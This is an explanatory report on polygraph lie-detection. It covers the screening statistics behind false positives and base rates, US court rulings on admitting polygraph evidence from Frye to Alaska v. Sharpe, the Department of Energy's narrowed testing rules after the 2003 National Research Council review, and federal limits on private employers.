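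Officials in several agencies told the committee that someone who passes a polygraph is "cleared". Some agencies gave new employees who had passed the usual access to classified material before their background investigations were complete. This is dangerous when the test has a lenient cut-off, because most spies will pass.

A cut-off that flags more people makes sense when a missed spy could do great damage, or when a false alarm would do relatively little harm. Rejecting an applicant is usually a smaller loss than removing a trained employee, and an airport can replace a baggage screener more easily than a laboratory can replace a nuclear physicist. The committee did not try to calculate the best cut-off because it thought that too little was known about many of the losses involved, and that people could reasonably disagree about how to weigh damage to morale against a slightly better chance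 of catching a spy.

### Why doctors can screen with imperfect tests

Doctors also use imperfect tests to look for uncommon conditions. Mammograms and the prostate-specific antigen blood test are relatively cheap ways to look for cancer. Doctors usually set the cut-off for a first test to catch most real cases, and accept that most positive results will be false. They can then order a biopsy, which is more expensive and invasive but more accurate.

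To see how much this helps, suppose a follow-up test detects 90% of spies, wrongly flags 1% of loyal people, and makes its errors independently of the polygraph. The agency gives it only to the 1,606 employees who failed the polygraph at the suspicious cut-off.

| Stage | Spies still under suspicion | Loyal employees still under suspicion | Share who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
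| After the polygraph | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| After the follow-up test | About 7 | About 16 | 31% |

The second test misses about one more spy, but it leaves the agency with 23 people to investigate instead of 1,606. The polygraph would have been useful because it reduced the number of people who needed the better test.

The committee knew of no method with greater demonstrated accuracy that could follow the polygraph and play the role of the biopsy. Many agencies' rules treated a failed polygraph as a reason for detailed investigation, which could in principle serve as the second stage. But investigating hundreds of people for each spy is expensive, and the National Research Council stressed that screening in stages requires follow-up tests of known accuracy. It found no serious research on combining the polygraph with other methods in this way. As the committee understood the Department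 of Energy's process, further investigation almost always cleared people who had made no admissions during the examination. Most of them were probably loyal, but an investigation may also clear a careful spy.

Repeating the polygraph helps much less. If both tests used the suspicious cut-off and their errors were independent, about six spies and 256 loyal employees would fail twice, which is still about 40 loyal employees per spy. The real result would probably be worse, because an employee who reacts to the word "espionage" out of fear may well react to it again.

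### Would testing only the most sensitive posts help?

In 2002 a commission led by William Webster, a former FBI director, recommended more polygraph screening at the FBI, but only for staff who might pose the greatest risk to national security. It argued that this limit "minimizes the risk of false positives". The National Research Council supported limiting the tests but called that claim "not strictly true". Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but it does not change the chance that a loyal employee who takes the test will fail.

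If the agency tests only the 1,000 employees in its most sensitive posts, and one of them is a spy, the suspicious cut-off flags about 160 loyal people instead of 1,598 and has an 80% chance of catching the spy. On average, it still flags about 200 loyal people for each spy it catches, and the other nine spies never take the test.

Narrowing raises the proportion of spies among those who fail if spies are concentrated in those posts, which is plausible because foreign agencies want the secrets kept there. If five of the ten spies are among the 1,000, the test catches four of them and flags about 159 loyal employees. If all ten are there, it catches eight and flags about 158 loyal employees, so about 5% of those who fail are spies. Someone who failed would have an even chance of being a spy only if one in six of the people tested were spies.

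The next table, taken from the National Research Council's calculations, shows how many truthful people fail for each liar caught when the test detects 80% of liars.

| Base rate | Accuracy index 0.90 | Accuracy index 0.80 | Accuracy index 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 452 | 634 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 45 | 63 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Raising the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 helps much more than improving the test from 0.70 to 0.90. An agency could therefore benefit from an earlier, independent screen that removed many loyal people before the polygraph. Choosing people by job title raises the base rate only if job title is a good predictor of spying.

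Testing fewer people is still useful because it produces fewer false alarms. The Department of Energy later reduced its testing from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. With a false-positive rate of 16%, that would cut the number of loyal people who fail from more than 3,200 to between 320 and 400. An agency can investigate this smaller group more thoroughly. The remaining tests cover the posts where a spy could do the most damage, though spies in those posts also have the most reason to learn countermeasures.

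The committee did not rule out all screening. It gave the example of several hundred detainees captured in Afghanistan in late 2001, a sizable share of whom might have belonged to Al Qaeda. Interrogators could have used a concealed information test about the layout of training camps, which few outsiders would know. The base rate would be far higher than among laboratory employees, and the questions would be much more specific, but translation and cultural differences could make the charts harder to interpret.

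## When courts exclude polygraph results and when they admit them

Suppose prosecutors charge Dana with theft, and she has passed a polygraph test arranged by her lawyer. If the test is any better than guessing, her pass is relevant because it makes her guilt less likely. But the examiner would testify as an expert, and an American judge must first decide whether jurors may hear an expert's opinion. The judge considers whether the method is reliable enough and whether the opinion would mislead or distract jurors more than help them. Most judges have excluded polygraph results on one of these grounds.

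### From general acceptance to the judge's own inquiry

The best-known American standard for new scientific evidence comes from a lie-detector case. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder defendant offered the result of a test by William Marston that measured only systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure at each heartbeat. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a method must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", which Marston's test had not yet done among physiologists and psychologists. American courts applied the *Frye* standard for most of the twentieth century, according to *State of Alaska v. Thomas Henry Alexander*, a 2015 decision by Alaska's court of appeals.

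The standard does not specify whose acceptance counts or what they must accept. In the New Mexico Supreme Court decision *Lee v. Martinez* (2004), Justice Pamela Minzner compared several surveys of scientists. In 1982 the Gallup Organization interviewed 155 members of a society for psychophysiology, the study of links between mental states and bodily reactions. About 61% called the polygraph a useful diagnostic tool when considered with other information. In 1997 Iacono and Lykken, two critics of the polygraph, asked members of the same society whether the comparison question test rested on sound psychological principles. Only 36% of those with an opinion said yes, compared with 77% for the concealed information test. Each side could therefore cite a survey, and the results do not conflict, because a scientist could consider the polygraph useful but its theory unsound.

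In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug had caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the *Frye* standard. Federal judges now had to examine for themselves whether a method was scientifically valid and fitted the facts of the case. The Court suggested these considerations, without making any of them decisive:

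1. Can researchers test the theory or technique, and have they done so?
2. Have other scientists reviewed it, and have journals published it?
3. What is its known or potential error rate, and do standards control how people use it?
4. Has it gained general acceptance among the relevant scientists?

Under *Daubert*, disagreement among scientists was no longer enough to keep polygraph results out of court. The Supreme Court's opinion also described cross-examination, opposing evidence and careful instructions to jurors as the usual ways of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence". Between 1995 and 1997, three federal appeals courts dropped their automatic bans on polygraph results and told trial judges to apply *Daubert*.

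This helped few defendants. State courts did not have to adopt *Daubert*, and judges who applied it could still find the polygraph too unreliable. They could also use Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, or a state equivalent, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the risk of prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value. In 1997 Connecticut's Supreme Court assumed that polygraph results satisfied *Daubert* and still excluded them all, because it thought they had little value and a high risk of prejudice.

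In a rare ruling in 1995, a federal judge in New Mexico agreed to admit a polygraph result in a tax case. Two leading supporters of the test, David Raskin and Charles Honts, scored the defendant's charts at +29 and +32, where +6 is enough for a truthful verdict. The government's expert found the same charts inconclusive. Prosecutors dropped the charges before the jury heard any of this evidence.

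### The airman who passed

The Supreme Court considered polygraph evidence directly in 1998. Edward Scheffer, an airman, was an informant for Air Force drug investigators. He gave a urine sample in April 1992, and three days later a military polygraph examiner asked him whether he had used illegal drugs since enlisting. He said no, and the examiner found no deception. The urine test then showed methamphetamine. Scheffer had meanwhile left his base without permission and stayed away for 13 days until an Iowa patrolman arrested him at a traffic stop.

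At his court-martial, Scheffer testified that he must have taken the drug without knowing it. He wanted to support this with his polygraph result, since a man who had unknowingly swallowed a drug could truthfully deny using it. The judge excluded the result under Military Rule of Evidence 707, which President George H. W. Bush had issued in 1991. The rule bars polygraph results, examiners' opinions, and any mention that someone took, refused or offered to take a test. The court-martial convicted Scheffer of drug use, unauthorized absence and writing 17 bad checks, and sentenced him to 30 months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge. The highest military appeals court reversed by three votes to two, holding that a total ban violated his constitutional right to present a defense.

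In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court restored Scheffer's conviction in an opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the military's ban on polygraph evidence was constitutional, but only four, including Thomas, accepted all of his reasons.

| Reason for upholding the ban | Justices who joined |
|---|---|
| Experts and courts disagree about whether the polygraph is reliable, so a ban is a reasonable way to keep out unreliable evidence | 8 |
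| The ban did not seriously damage the defense, because Scheffer could still testify and give his account of the facts | 8 |
| Jurors should judge credibility themselves and might give an examiner's opinion too much weight | 4 |
| Arguments about the questions, the examiner and possible countermeasures would prolong trials and distract jurors | 4 |

Thomas's majority opinion cited estimates of the polygraph's accuracy ranging from 87% to little better than a coin toss. It did not find the polygraph inaccurate, but concluded that governments could reasonably adopt different rules. The Constitution therefore allows a ban without requiring one. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the eight justices in the majority, doubted that a total ban was wise.

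Courts have sometimes given reasons in *Scheffer* that lacked majority support more authority than they had. For example, Wyoming's Supreme Court has quoted the opinion for the principle that "the jury is the lie detector", but that line comes from a part that only four of the nine justices joined.

Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented from Thomas's opinion, argued that a defendant's own word persuades jurors less than independent support for it. He also pointed out that courts admit other fallible evidence. In a 1978 experiment he cited, researchers divided 80 volunteers into 20 groups of four, and one person in each group collected a package from a doorkeeper and signed for it. Experts then tried to identify who had collected each package.

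| Method | Correct, leaving out undecided cases | Correct, counting every case |
|---|---|---|
| Polygraph | 95% | 90% |
| Handwriting | 94% | 85% |
| Eyewitness (the doorkeeper) | 64% | 35% |
| Fingerprints | 100% | 20% |

This is weaker support than it looks because the polygraph examiner only had to choose one of four people and could compare their charts. At a trial there is usually one defendant, and the examiner cannot assume that anyone tested is guilty. The experiment does show how fallible an eyewitness can be, which supports Stevens's point that courts don't demand near-perfect accuracy from every kind of evidence.

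Stevens also argued that a passed test is better evidence than a failed one, because the polygraph wrongly flags truthful people more often than it misses liars. The Office of Technology Assessment's laboratory figures support this argument. Excluding undecided cases, truthful people were 5.7 times as likely as guilty people to pass (80% against 14%), while guilty people were 4.3 times as likely as truthful people to fail (86% against 20%). Applying these figures to a defendant's test assumes that the defendant took only one test and would have reported it whatever the result.

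### Trusted for security but not at trial

The Defense Department gave more than 400,000 polygraph tests between 1981 and 1997, and Scheffer's lawyers argued that a government so dependent on the test could not call it unreliable. Five justices, Stevens and the four for whom Kennedy wrote, saw an inconsistency in the government's position. The majority, including Kennedy's group, replied that using polygraphs outside court differs in character from using them as trial evidence and has less severe consequences.

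Using a polygraph result as an investigative lead differs in kind from using it as evidence at trial. An investigator who follows up a failed test may find out that it was wrong, whereas jurors give a verdict without investigating further. But officials also use results to make decisions. As Minzner noted, courts have let police officers count a failed test among their reasons for an arrest, let prison officials use results in disciplinary hearings, and let a judge use one to set how much an embezzler had to repay. Federal agencies could also reject job applicants because of their polygraph charts. The case for treating these decisions differently from trials has to rest on their consequences alone.

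Going to prison is usually more serious than losing a job, which is a good reason to stop prosecutors from using a failed polygraph test to convict someone. It gives little support for excluding a pass offered by the defendant. If the pass is correct, excluding it may help convict an innocent person, and criminal law generally treats that as a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one.

The National Research Council later found the most support for polygraph tests about single incidents and the least for screening. Yet agencies rely on the polygraph most heavily for screening, and courts exclude results about single incidents. Scheffer's own test was closer to screening, though, because nobody yet knew about the methamphetamine and the examiner asked about any drug use since enlistment. The majority could therefore reasonably say that government use does not prove the test reliable enough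 for a trial, but it had less reason to treat all uses outside court as limited or mild.

### Four ways to handle a result

While considering *Lee v. Martinez*, New Mexico's Supreme Court asked Judge Richard Knowles to hold a hearing on polygraph evidence. His findings, attached to Minzner's opinion, include a survey of the law in 2003. The table applies the main rules to the test that Dana's lawyer arranged.

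| Rule | Where it applied in 2003 | What happens to Dana's pass |
|---|---|---|
| Total exclusion | 27 states, Washington, D.C., and two federal circuits | The jury never hears of it |
| Admission by prior agreement | 17 states, and two more for limited purposes | The jury hears it only if the prosecutor agreed beforehand |
| Judge's discretion | South Carolina and most federal circuits | The judge may admit it but usually does not |
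| Admission under set conditions | New Mexico | The jury can hear it if the examination met the conditions, unless the judge finds a specific reason to exclude it |

Louisiana and Michigan allowed results only in proceedings after trial. Legislatures can also change the rules. A California court ended that state's automatic ban in 1982, but the legislature restored it.

### How New Mexico and Alaska used the same review

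In 2004, New Mexico's Rule 11-707 required polygraph examiners to have at least five years' experience or equivalent training, plus at least 20 hours of further training in the year before the test. The examiner had to learn about the person's background and health beforehand, ask at least two relevant questions, record at least three charts, score them numerically, and make an audio or video recording of the whole session. The relevant-irrelevant test could not qualify because examiners do not score it numerically.

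Several defendants wanted to use results under this rule. Prosecutors objected that the results also had to satisfy New Mexico's version of *Daubert*. After a seven-day hearing, Knowles agreed with the prosecutors and found the polygraph too unreliable. The state Supreme Court reviewed the question for itself and unanimously reached the opposite conclusion, relying heavily on the National Research Council's 2003 review. It ordered trial judges to follow Rule 11-707 without a new reliability hearing each time. Judges could still exclude a particular result as confusing or unfairly prejudicial, but not because they distrusted polygraphs in general.

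Minzner cited the review's accuracy figures for specific-incident tests. She also reported its warnings about countermeasures, frightened innocent people and weaker performance in practice, but she treated these as points for cross-examination. She objected on grounds of fairness that officials who rely on the polygraph in their own decisions often oppose it when a defendant passes.

The review supports her claim that the test has some value, but her reasoning is weaker on whether that value is enough. She held that prosecutors, by citing studies in which the technique performed badly, had conceded that it could be tested. But a technique that had failed every study would also meet that requirement. She also relied on testimony that the polygraph is about as accurate as X-rays and MRI scans. The National Research Council, however, had cited experience with medical tests as a reason to expect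 the polygraph to do worse in practice.

Alaska's courts took longer to settle the question. The state's Supreme Court excluded polygraph results under *Frye* in 1970 and adopted *Daubert* in 1999. Thomas Alexander and James Griffith, who faced separate charges of sexually abusing minors, then asked to use results from Raskin, who had concluded that both were truthful. At a joint hearing, Raskin put the accuracy of a well-run test at 90% or more. Iacono, testifying for the state, said the better studies found an average accuracy of about 70%.

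The two trial judges agreed to admit the results if each defendant took another test from an examiner chosen by the state, testified, and faced cross-examination. The retest addressed the "friendly examiner" problem, the concern that people may react differently, or examiners may interpret charts differently, when the defense has hired the examiner. Raskin had been more than 90% confident that Griffith was truthful, but Griffith apparently failed the state's test and then pleaded guilty. The plea does not prove that Raskin was wrong, but without the retest a jury might have heard only his result.

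In *State of Alaska v. Thomas Henry Alexander* (2015), the appeals court upheld the judges' decision to admit polygraph results but did not endorse the polygraph. The court could overturn only a clearly unreasonable ruling, and it noted that it would probably have had to uphold the opposite ruling on the same evidence. Soon afterward, a judge in another case read the record of the Alexander hearing and excluded the polygraph results.

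Alaska's Supreme Court resolved the conflict on January 4, 2019, according to Justia's *Alaska v. Sharpe* (2019). It decided that appeals courts should judge scientific validity for themselves and unanimously found that comparison question tests did not meet the *Daubert* standard. The New Mexico court had used the 2003 review's accuracy figures, while the Alaska court quoted the review's finding that researchers had not developed and tested theories of what produces the reactions. These passages are compatible because a test can perform above chance even if nobody can explain when it will fail. New Mexico's court left that uncertainty to the jury, but Alaska's counted it against the side offering the evidence. The Alaska court did not rule out changing its mind if better evidence appeared.

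### Does an unknown base rate make the result useless?

The Alaska court also reasoned that nobody knows what share of the people who take these tests are lying, so nobody can tell whether the error rate is acceptable. *State v. Sharpe* (2019), a legal commentary on the ruling, objects that this reasoning confuses the strength of evidence with the final probability of guilt.

The base rate changes the final probability but not the strength of the evidence. In an example from New Mexico, a test is right 90% of the time for both truthful and deceptive people, and only 10 of 100 defendants are truthful. A pass multiplies the odds of truthfulness by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1, so a defendant who passes has a 50% chance of being truthful. Jurors can base their starting odds on the other evidence in the case instead of on the rate among defendants in general.

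As the commentary argues, an unknown base rate is a poor reason to exclude polygraph results, and the Alaska court had accepted voice identification in 1999 without asking about the base rate. The dispute over the polygraph's accuracy is a stronger reason. At Iacono's average of about 70%, a pass multiplies the odds that a defendant is truthful by only 2.3, which raises a 10% chance to 21% instead of 50%.

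Jurors may also commit a version of the prosecutor's fallacy by taking "90% accurate" to mean that a defendant who passed is 90% likely to be truthful. Knowles thought that if courts ever admitted polygraph results, they should bar the side offering them from quoting any accuracy percentage when it questioned the examiner. That would prevent this mistake, but jurors would have to guess how much weight the result deserved.

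### Why should agreement make a difference?

In *State v. Valdez* (1962), Arizona's Supreme Court allowed polygraph results as evidence when both sides agree to admit them, and other states followed. Usually the two sides agree before the test that the jury may hear the result, and the side it hurts may still cross-examine the examiner. This exception is puzzling if courts exclude polygraph results for being inaccurate, because an agreement does not make the test more accurate.

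What an agreement does prevent is selective reporting. A defendant who arranges private tests can hide the failures. Take the laboratory rates above, with 80% of truthful people and 14% of guilty people passing, and suppose that a defendant may take up to three tests and report only a pass. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting at least one pass is:

Truthful defendant: 1 − 0.20³ ≈ 99%

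Guilty defendant: 1 − 0.86³ ≈ 36%

A truthful defendant is now only 2.7 times as likely as a guilty one to have a pass to report, down from 5.7 times with a single test. An agreement made beforehand to report one test, whatever its result, would bring the ratio back to 5.7.

Some courts have gone further and argued that agreement makes the test more accurate, because the sides choose a more impartial examiner and the defendant has more to fear from failing. The first reason is sound, but the second has the same problem as other arguments about high stakes, since an innocent defendant will also be more afraid. Other courts make no claim about accuracy and hold both sides to their agreement, which may be fair to the parties but does little to protect the jury from a wrong result. Wisconsin admitted results by agreement for seven years and stopped in 1981, partly because courts had not developed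 adequate standards for judging the tests. Military Rule 707 excludes results even when both sides want them admitted.

Wyoming's courts are still divided over what the rule should be. In February 2025, Justice Fenn (2025) upheld Samuel Nania's sexual assault conviction in *Nania v. State*. The trial judge had excluded a polygraph test that Nania's lawyer said Nania had passed. The prosecution had not agreed to admit the test, and Nania's lawyer had brought the examiner to the hearing but never formally presented the report or the questions. The court also thought the result would have made no difference, because Nania had admitted sexual contact to several people and had texted that he "started to rape" the woman.

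Two of the five justices agreed with the outcome but not with the treatment of the polygraph. Justice Boomgaarden, joined by the chief justice, argued that Wyoming had never automatically banned tests without an agreement, and that the judge should have examined this test's reliability under *Daubert*. A 1977 Wyoming decision had required some proof of reliability even when both sides agreed. Boomgaarden's approach would not guarantee admission, and judges elsewhere who have examined reliability this way have usually excluded the results.

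### What the jury may hear without the result

A court that excludes a polygraph result may still admit what the person said during the examination. If Dana fails and then tells the examiner that she took $200, a prosecutor can generally use that admission against her, as long as she spoke voluntarily and the police respected her rights. Even Military Rule 707 does not exclude statements made during an examination if they are otherwise admissible.

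Dana's denials are harder to admit. Hearsay rules generally let prosecutors use a defendant's earlier statements but stop defendants from offering their own to prove that what they said is true. This was the reason for the second condition in Alaska. Raskin could not explain a passed test without repeating Alexander's denials, and jurors would probably treat those denials as evidence. *State of Alaska v. Thomas Henry Alexander* explained that this would matter much less if Alexander gave the same account in court and faced cross-examination.

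Dana may also argue that she confessed only because the examiner insisted the machine had caught her lying. To do so, she would have to tell the jury about the polygraph, which the rules otherwise exclude, and prosecutors may then want to describe the examination themselves. Knowles's survey cites a federal appeals court that recognized the use of polygraph evidence to answer a claim that investigators had coerced a confession.

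## How the US Department of Energy narrowed its testing after the 2003 review

The Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, requested the 2003 review during a dispute about polygraph testing of the people who work there. After the review, the department rewrote its rules and tested far fewer people, but it continued screening.

### From a spy scare to a legal requirement

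The department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, ended general polygraph screening in 1953 because false positives were hurting morale and recruitment, Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico said at a 2003 hearing (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *DOE Polygraph Program*, 2003). Until 1999 the department itself used the polygraph only to investigate specific events, according to the Congressional Research Service.

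In 1998 intelligence evidence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the department's laboratories. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen who worked at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. They indicted him on 59 felony counts over his handling of classified information, and he pleaded guilty to one, unlawfully keeping national security information. Meanwhile, President Clinton had ordered the department to strengthen its defenses against spying and to consider polygraph screening. In March 1999 the department began testing about 800 people in high-risk programs.

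Congress soon demanded more testing than the department wanted. In August 1999 the department proposed testing 3,000 people. That fall Congress raised the number to 13,000 and made the tests, previously up to the energy secretary, a legal requirement. In December Secretary Bill Richardson announced that testing 800 would be enough and promised to seek a change in the law. Congress instead expanded the program again in 2000 to include people with access to "sensitive compartmented information", a tightly restricted class of intelligence. By then the requirement could have covered more than 20,000 people.

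Many laboratory scientists objected. In December 2001 Congress partly reversed its position and ordered the department to write rules for a new polygraph program, taking into account the review then under way. The National Research Council reports that Congress also suspended the existing program that month.

### The committee's advice

The committee concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening". It reached this conclusion about the department's laboratories but applied it to federal agencies generally.

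The National Research Council also recommended that agencies that used polygraph screening anyway treat a failed test only as a trigger for detailed investigation, not as a basis for personnel action, and pay close attention to the spies who would pass. The committee accepted that screening might deter misconduct or prompt admissions, which might justify some testing. But it warned that testing could also lower morale and drive away people with rare skills, and that officials who trusted the results too much might relax other precautions.

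The committee thought the department should consider other ways to protect its secrets. A separate commission had recommended changes in management and technology that would make secrets harder to steal and thefts easier to notice, without relying on how people react to questions.

### From no change to five triggers

In April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed keeping the program unchanged, citing the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. He argued that the department already followed the committee's advice because it used test results only alongside other information and to trigger investigations. Most of the public comments were critical. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who had chaired the committee, told senators that the proposal "paid only lip service" to its conclusions. The department had made deterring and detecting spies its priority and put the consequences of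 wrong results second. Fienberg replied that its first concern should be spies who pass the test, because passing could justify their continued access to secrets.

Deputy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow then reviewed the policy and told the same hearing in September 2003 that the committee's report had changed his mind. He recommended mandatory tests for about 4,500 people with regular access to the most sensitive information, and occasional random tests for about 6,000 others.

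Bingaman, who had helped to start the review, was only partly satisfied. He said that the committee had found screening unreliable and that the department had decided to continue it "but not as much". Using the committee's table, he estimated that testing 5,000 people would still produce about 800 false alarms. McSlarrow answered that the department's actual rate of positive results was far lower, but he would give numbers only in a closed session. A test that flags so few people, however, will also miss most spies.

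The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2005) turned McSlarrow's plan into a formal proposal. Ten sources sent written comments, and only one supported the department's reliance on the polygraph. In its final rule, the Department of Energy (2006) made a further change and dropped the routine test for people with access to top secret information. They would instead have a counterintelligence evaluation, which is a review of their security file and other information, when they applied for a sensitive post and at least every five years afterward. The department would require a polygraph test in only five situations:

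1. The evaluation reveals signs of hidden or hostile foreign ties.
2. An employee is about to join work inside the department that involves another agency, and that agency requires a test.
3. An employee is about to be lent to another agency, which asks for a test.
4. The department selects an employee at random.
5. Specific facts suggest a security incident with a foreign connection, and the department orders a specific-incident test.

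| Date | Plan | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | First screening program | About 800 |
| August 1999 | Department's proposal | 3,000 |
| Fall 1999 | Congress's requirement | 13,000 |
| 2000 | Congress's second expansion | Potentially more than 20,000 |
| January 2005 | Narrower proposal | About 4,500, plus random tests |
| September 2006 | Final rule | 2,000 to 2,500 in 2006–2007 |

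The figures of more than 20,000 and 2,000 to 2,500 measure different things, so the apparent cut of about 90% overstates the reduction in testing. The first is the number of people who could have faced a test every five years, or about 4,000 a year on average. The second, according to the Congressional Research Service, is the number the department expected to test in 2006–2007. The planned rate of testing therefore fell by 38% to 50% if that period means one year, or by 69% to 75% if it means two. Either reduction is large, but many people who no longer faced a regular test could still be selected at random.

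### How much screening remained

The Congressional Research Service summarized the 2006 rule as ending screening tests "without specific cause", apart from random ones. This overstates the change, because employees could also be tested without being under suspicion if another agency required it. The pool for random tests included everyone subject to the five-year evaluations, staff in several security offices, people with regular access to certain nuclear weapons information, and administrators of classified computer systems.

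The first trigger is better supported because evidence of hidden foreign ties should raise the base rate. But the examiner still asks the general counterintelligence questions about espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks, foreign contacts and damage to government systems. These questions are as ambiguous here as in any other screening test.

Only the fifth trigger leads to a specific-incident test, the kind for which the committee found the most support. The committee also documented substantial errors in these tests. Two commenters objected that such errors could mislead an investigation, and the Department of Energy was wrong to dismiss this as largely speculative. Its argument that such a test could be useful alongside other evidence was stronger.

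### Did Congress leave the department a choice?

Several commenters wanted the Department of Energy to stop using the polygraph altogether. The department replied that this would be illegal, because Congress had known about the scientific controversy when it ordered a new polygraph program. This is a persuasive argument against total abolition.

The mandate from Congress is a weaker argument for screening. Congress had arranged for its earlier orders to test particular groups to lapse once the new rule was fully in force. McSlarrow told the senators that the department therefore did not consider itself bound by those orders when writing the rule. On that reading, the department could probably have met the new requirement with only specific-incident tests and tests based on evidence of foreign ties, but it chose to include random tests as well.

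### Did the review object only to sole reliance?

The Department of Energy also had to explain how it could continue screening after the committee had found the test too inaccurate to rely on. It argued that this finding applied only to using results "as the sole basis for decisionmaking". On that reading, it could treat a failed test as an investigative lead and use other methods to separate spies from loyal employees.

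The committee rejected reliance on the polygraph in employee screening, and its conclusion does not contain the word "sole" or an equivalent. Its advice about triggers was for agencies that might screen anyway, but the department treated that advice as if it answered the main objection. At the hearing, Bingaman asked whether the department was still using the polygraph for screening even though the committee believed the evidence did not support it. Fienberg said that was correct.

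The department's reading has some basis in the review. The committee had told agencies to use results "only in conjunction with other information" and had not ruled out every screening program. An investigative lead can also be useful without being accurate enough to decide a case. McSlarrow compared a failed polygraph to an anonymous tip, which officials investigate even though it may come from a mistaken or malicious person.

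The comparison works only if investigators have a good way to check the lead. A tip often describes something they can look into, such as a meeting or a missing document, while a strong reaction to "Have you been involved in espionage?" gives them no place or date to start from. Fienberg doubted that the department would open a full investigation because of an anonymous tip, and noted that no scientific follow-up test existed for someone who failed the polygraph. The department listed the tools it would use instead, including financial records and foreign travel, but gave no figures for how well they distinguish spies from loyal employees.

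Using a failed test only as a lead also does not help catch spies who pass. McSlarrow accepted that any screening program would miss some spies, but he argued that background checks miss them too and that several imperfect methods together are safer than one. That is true if each method adds information and officials do not relax the other checks when someone passes one, but the committee had found essentially no research on how much information the polygraph adds.

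### Does random testing deter spies?

The department defended random tests mainly as a deterrent. Its proposal quoted the committee's statements that polygraph testing "may have a deterrent value" and that predictable testing probably deters less than random testing. The second statement compares two kinds of testing but does not establish that either deters spies, or that the effect is large enough to justify the false alarms.

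When Bingaman asked whether there was reliable scientific evidence of deterrence, McSlarrow replied, "I do not think we know that." He still believed the effect was significant, and thought even a modest one was worth having given the secrets at stake. Bingaman suspected the tests might put off as many honest scientists as spies. Fienberg said his committee had found no scientific evidence on the question, and that its members' views ranged from belief in a deterrent effect to belief that there was none.

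Two commenters on the 2005 proposal argued that random screening would contribute nothing to security or deterrence. In its 2006 reply, the Department of Energy objected that they had offered no support for this claim, although its own deputy secretary had admitted having no proof that the screening would help. The department could reasonably decide to act under uncertainty when the possible damage was so great, but that decision depended on a judgment about which risks to accept, which the 2003 review did not settle.

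### What "not solely" prevents

The department's 2000 rule barred it from taking an "adverse personnel action" solely because of a failed or inconclusive test. Such actions included dismissal, demotion and suspension for more than 14 days. But the screening program existed to decide who could have access to secrets, and the ban did not mention access. McSlarrow told the senators that the ban prohibited "a use of the polygraph not really contemplated by the rule". The 2006 rule also banned adverse recommendations about access based solely on a failed or inconclusive test, and it barred the department from substituting a failed test for any other required investigation.

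Investigators cannot recommend revoking an employee's access if the polygraph result is the only evidence they have against the employee.

The weakness of the rule against relying "solely" on the polygraph is that it sets no minimum for the other evidence. Suppose that 2,000 loyal employees take the test and 3% fail, about the share of positive results that the Defense Department had reported. Suppose also that investigating anyone's finances and travel has a 10% chance of turning up a problem, such as an unexplained deposit or an unreported foreign contact. The Energy Department investigates the 60 people who failed and finds problems in six cases. It can now act against those six without relying solely on the polygraph. About 194 of their colleagues have the same kind of problem in their records, but the department doesn't investigate them because they passed. The department has followed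 the rule, but which loyal employees get into trouble still depends on their polygraph results.

The ban also did not limit the investigation. Under the 2006 rule, the department could interview the employee at length, arrange another polygraph test, and examine financial, credit and travel records. It had to inform the employee's managers if significant issues remained that did not come solely from the polygraph. For example, a failed test might require this notice if the department also found an unexplained deposit, but not on its own.

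A ban on adverse recommendations does little for an applicant whose evaluation never ends, because delay can do much of the same harm as a refusal. McSlarrow acknowledged that in some cases "there is just not a decision ever made", because officials were unwilling to grant access without more information. He proposed a review board to help settle such cases. The final rule allowed the department to convene one but did not require it, and set no deadline for completing an evaluation. The 2000 rule had stated that nobody would lose or be refused access before the evaluation was complete, but the 2006 rule omitted that sentence.

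The department generally had to deny access to an employee who refused a required test, but one who failed could keep access if investigators found nothing else. An honest scientist who distrusted the polygraph therefore had a strong reason to take it anyway.

The ban applied only to failed and inconclusive tests, although the committee had been especially worried about officials' trust in passed ones. A separate Department of Energy program gave some people interim access to secrets before their background investigations were complete, partly because they had passed a polygraph. After the committee's report, McSlarrow ordered a review of this practice. The department concluded that the program had enough "checks and balances" and continued to use the polygraph in it. It then left the program out of the new rule, on the grounds that interim clearances were a separate matter.

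### The rule in 2026

McSlarrow had recommended that, within two years of the new rule taking effect, the department reconsider who should be tested. As of August 12, 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US federal rules, still listed the same five grounds for testing and the same groups in the random pool. The department can still require a test from an employee who is not suspected of anything.

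## How other security agencies and employers use the test

A private company could not legally run a screening program like the Department of Energy's. In 1988 Congress restricted polygraph testing by private employers but left government agencies free to test their own staff and applicants. One of those agencies, US Customs and Border Protection, tested about 33,000 job applicants in four years.

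### What the 1988 law forbids

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie detector test. According to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008), an employer also may not ask about the results of a test taken elsewhere, or punish anyone for refusing one. An employer who breaks the law risks a civil penalty and a lawsuit for reinstatement and lost wages.

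The main exception could apply to Dana's clinic. An employer may request a polygraph test while investigating a theft or other economic loss if the employee had access to the missing property and the employer reasonably suspects them of involvement. Both conditions must be met, so Dana's key to the cash box would probably not be enough without other evidence against her. The clinic would have to tell her in writing which loss it was investigating and why it suspected her. She could refuse the test or stop it at any time, and the examiner could ask only relevant questions that she had already seen in writing.

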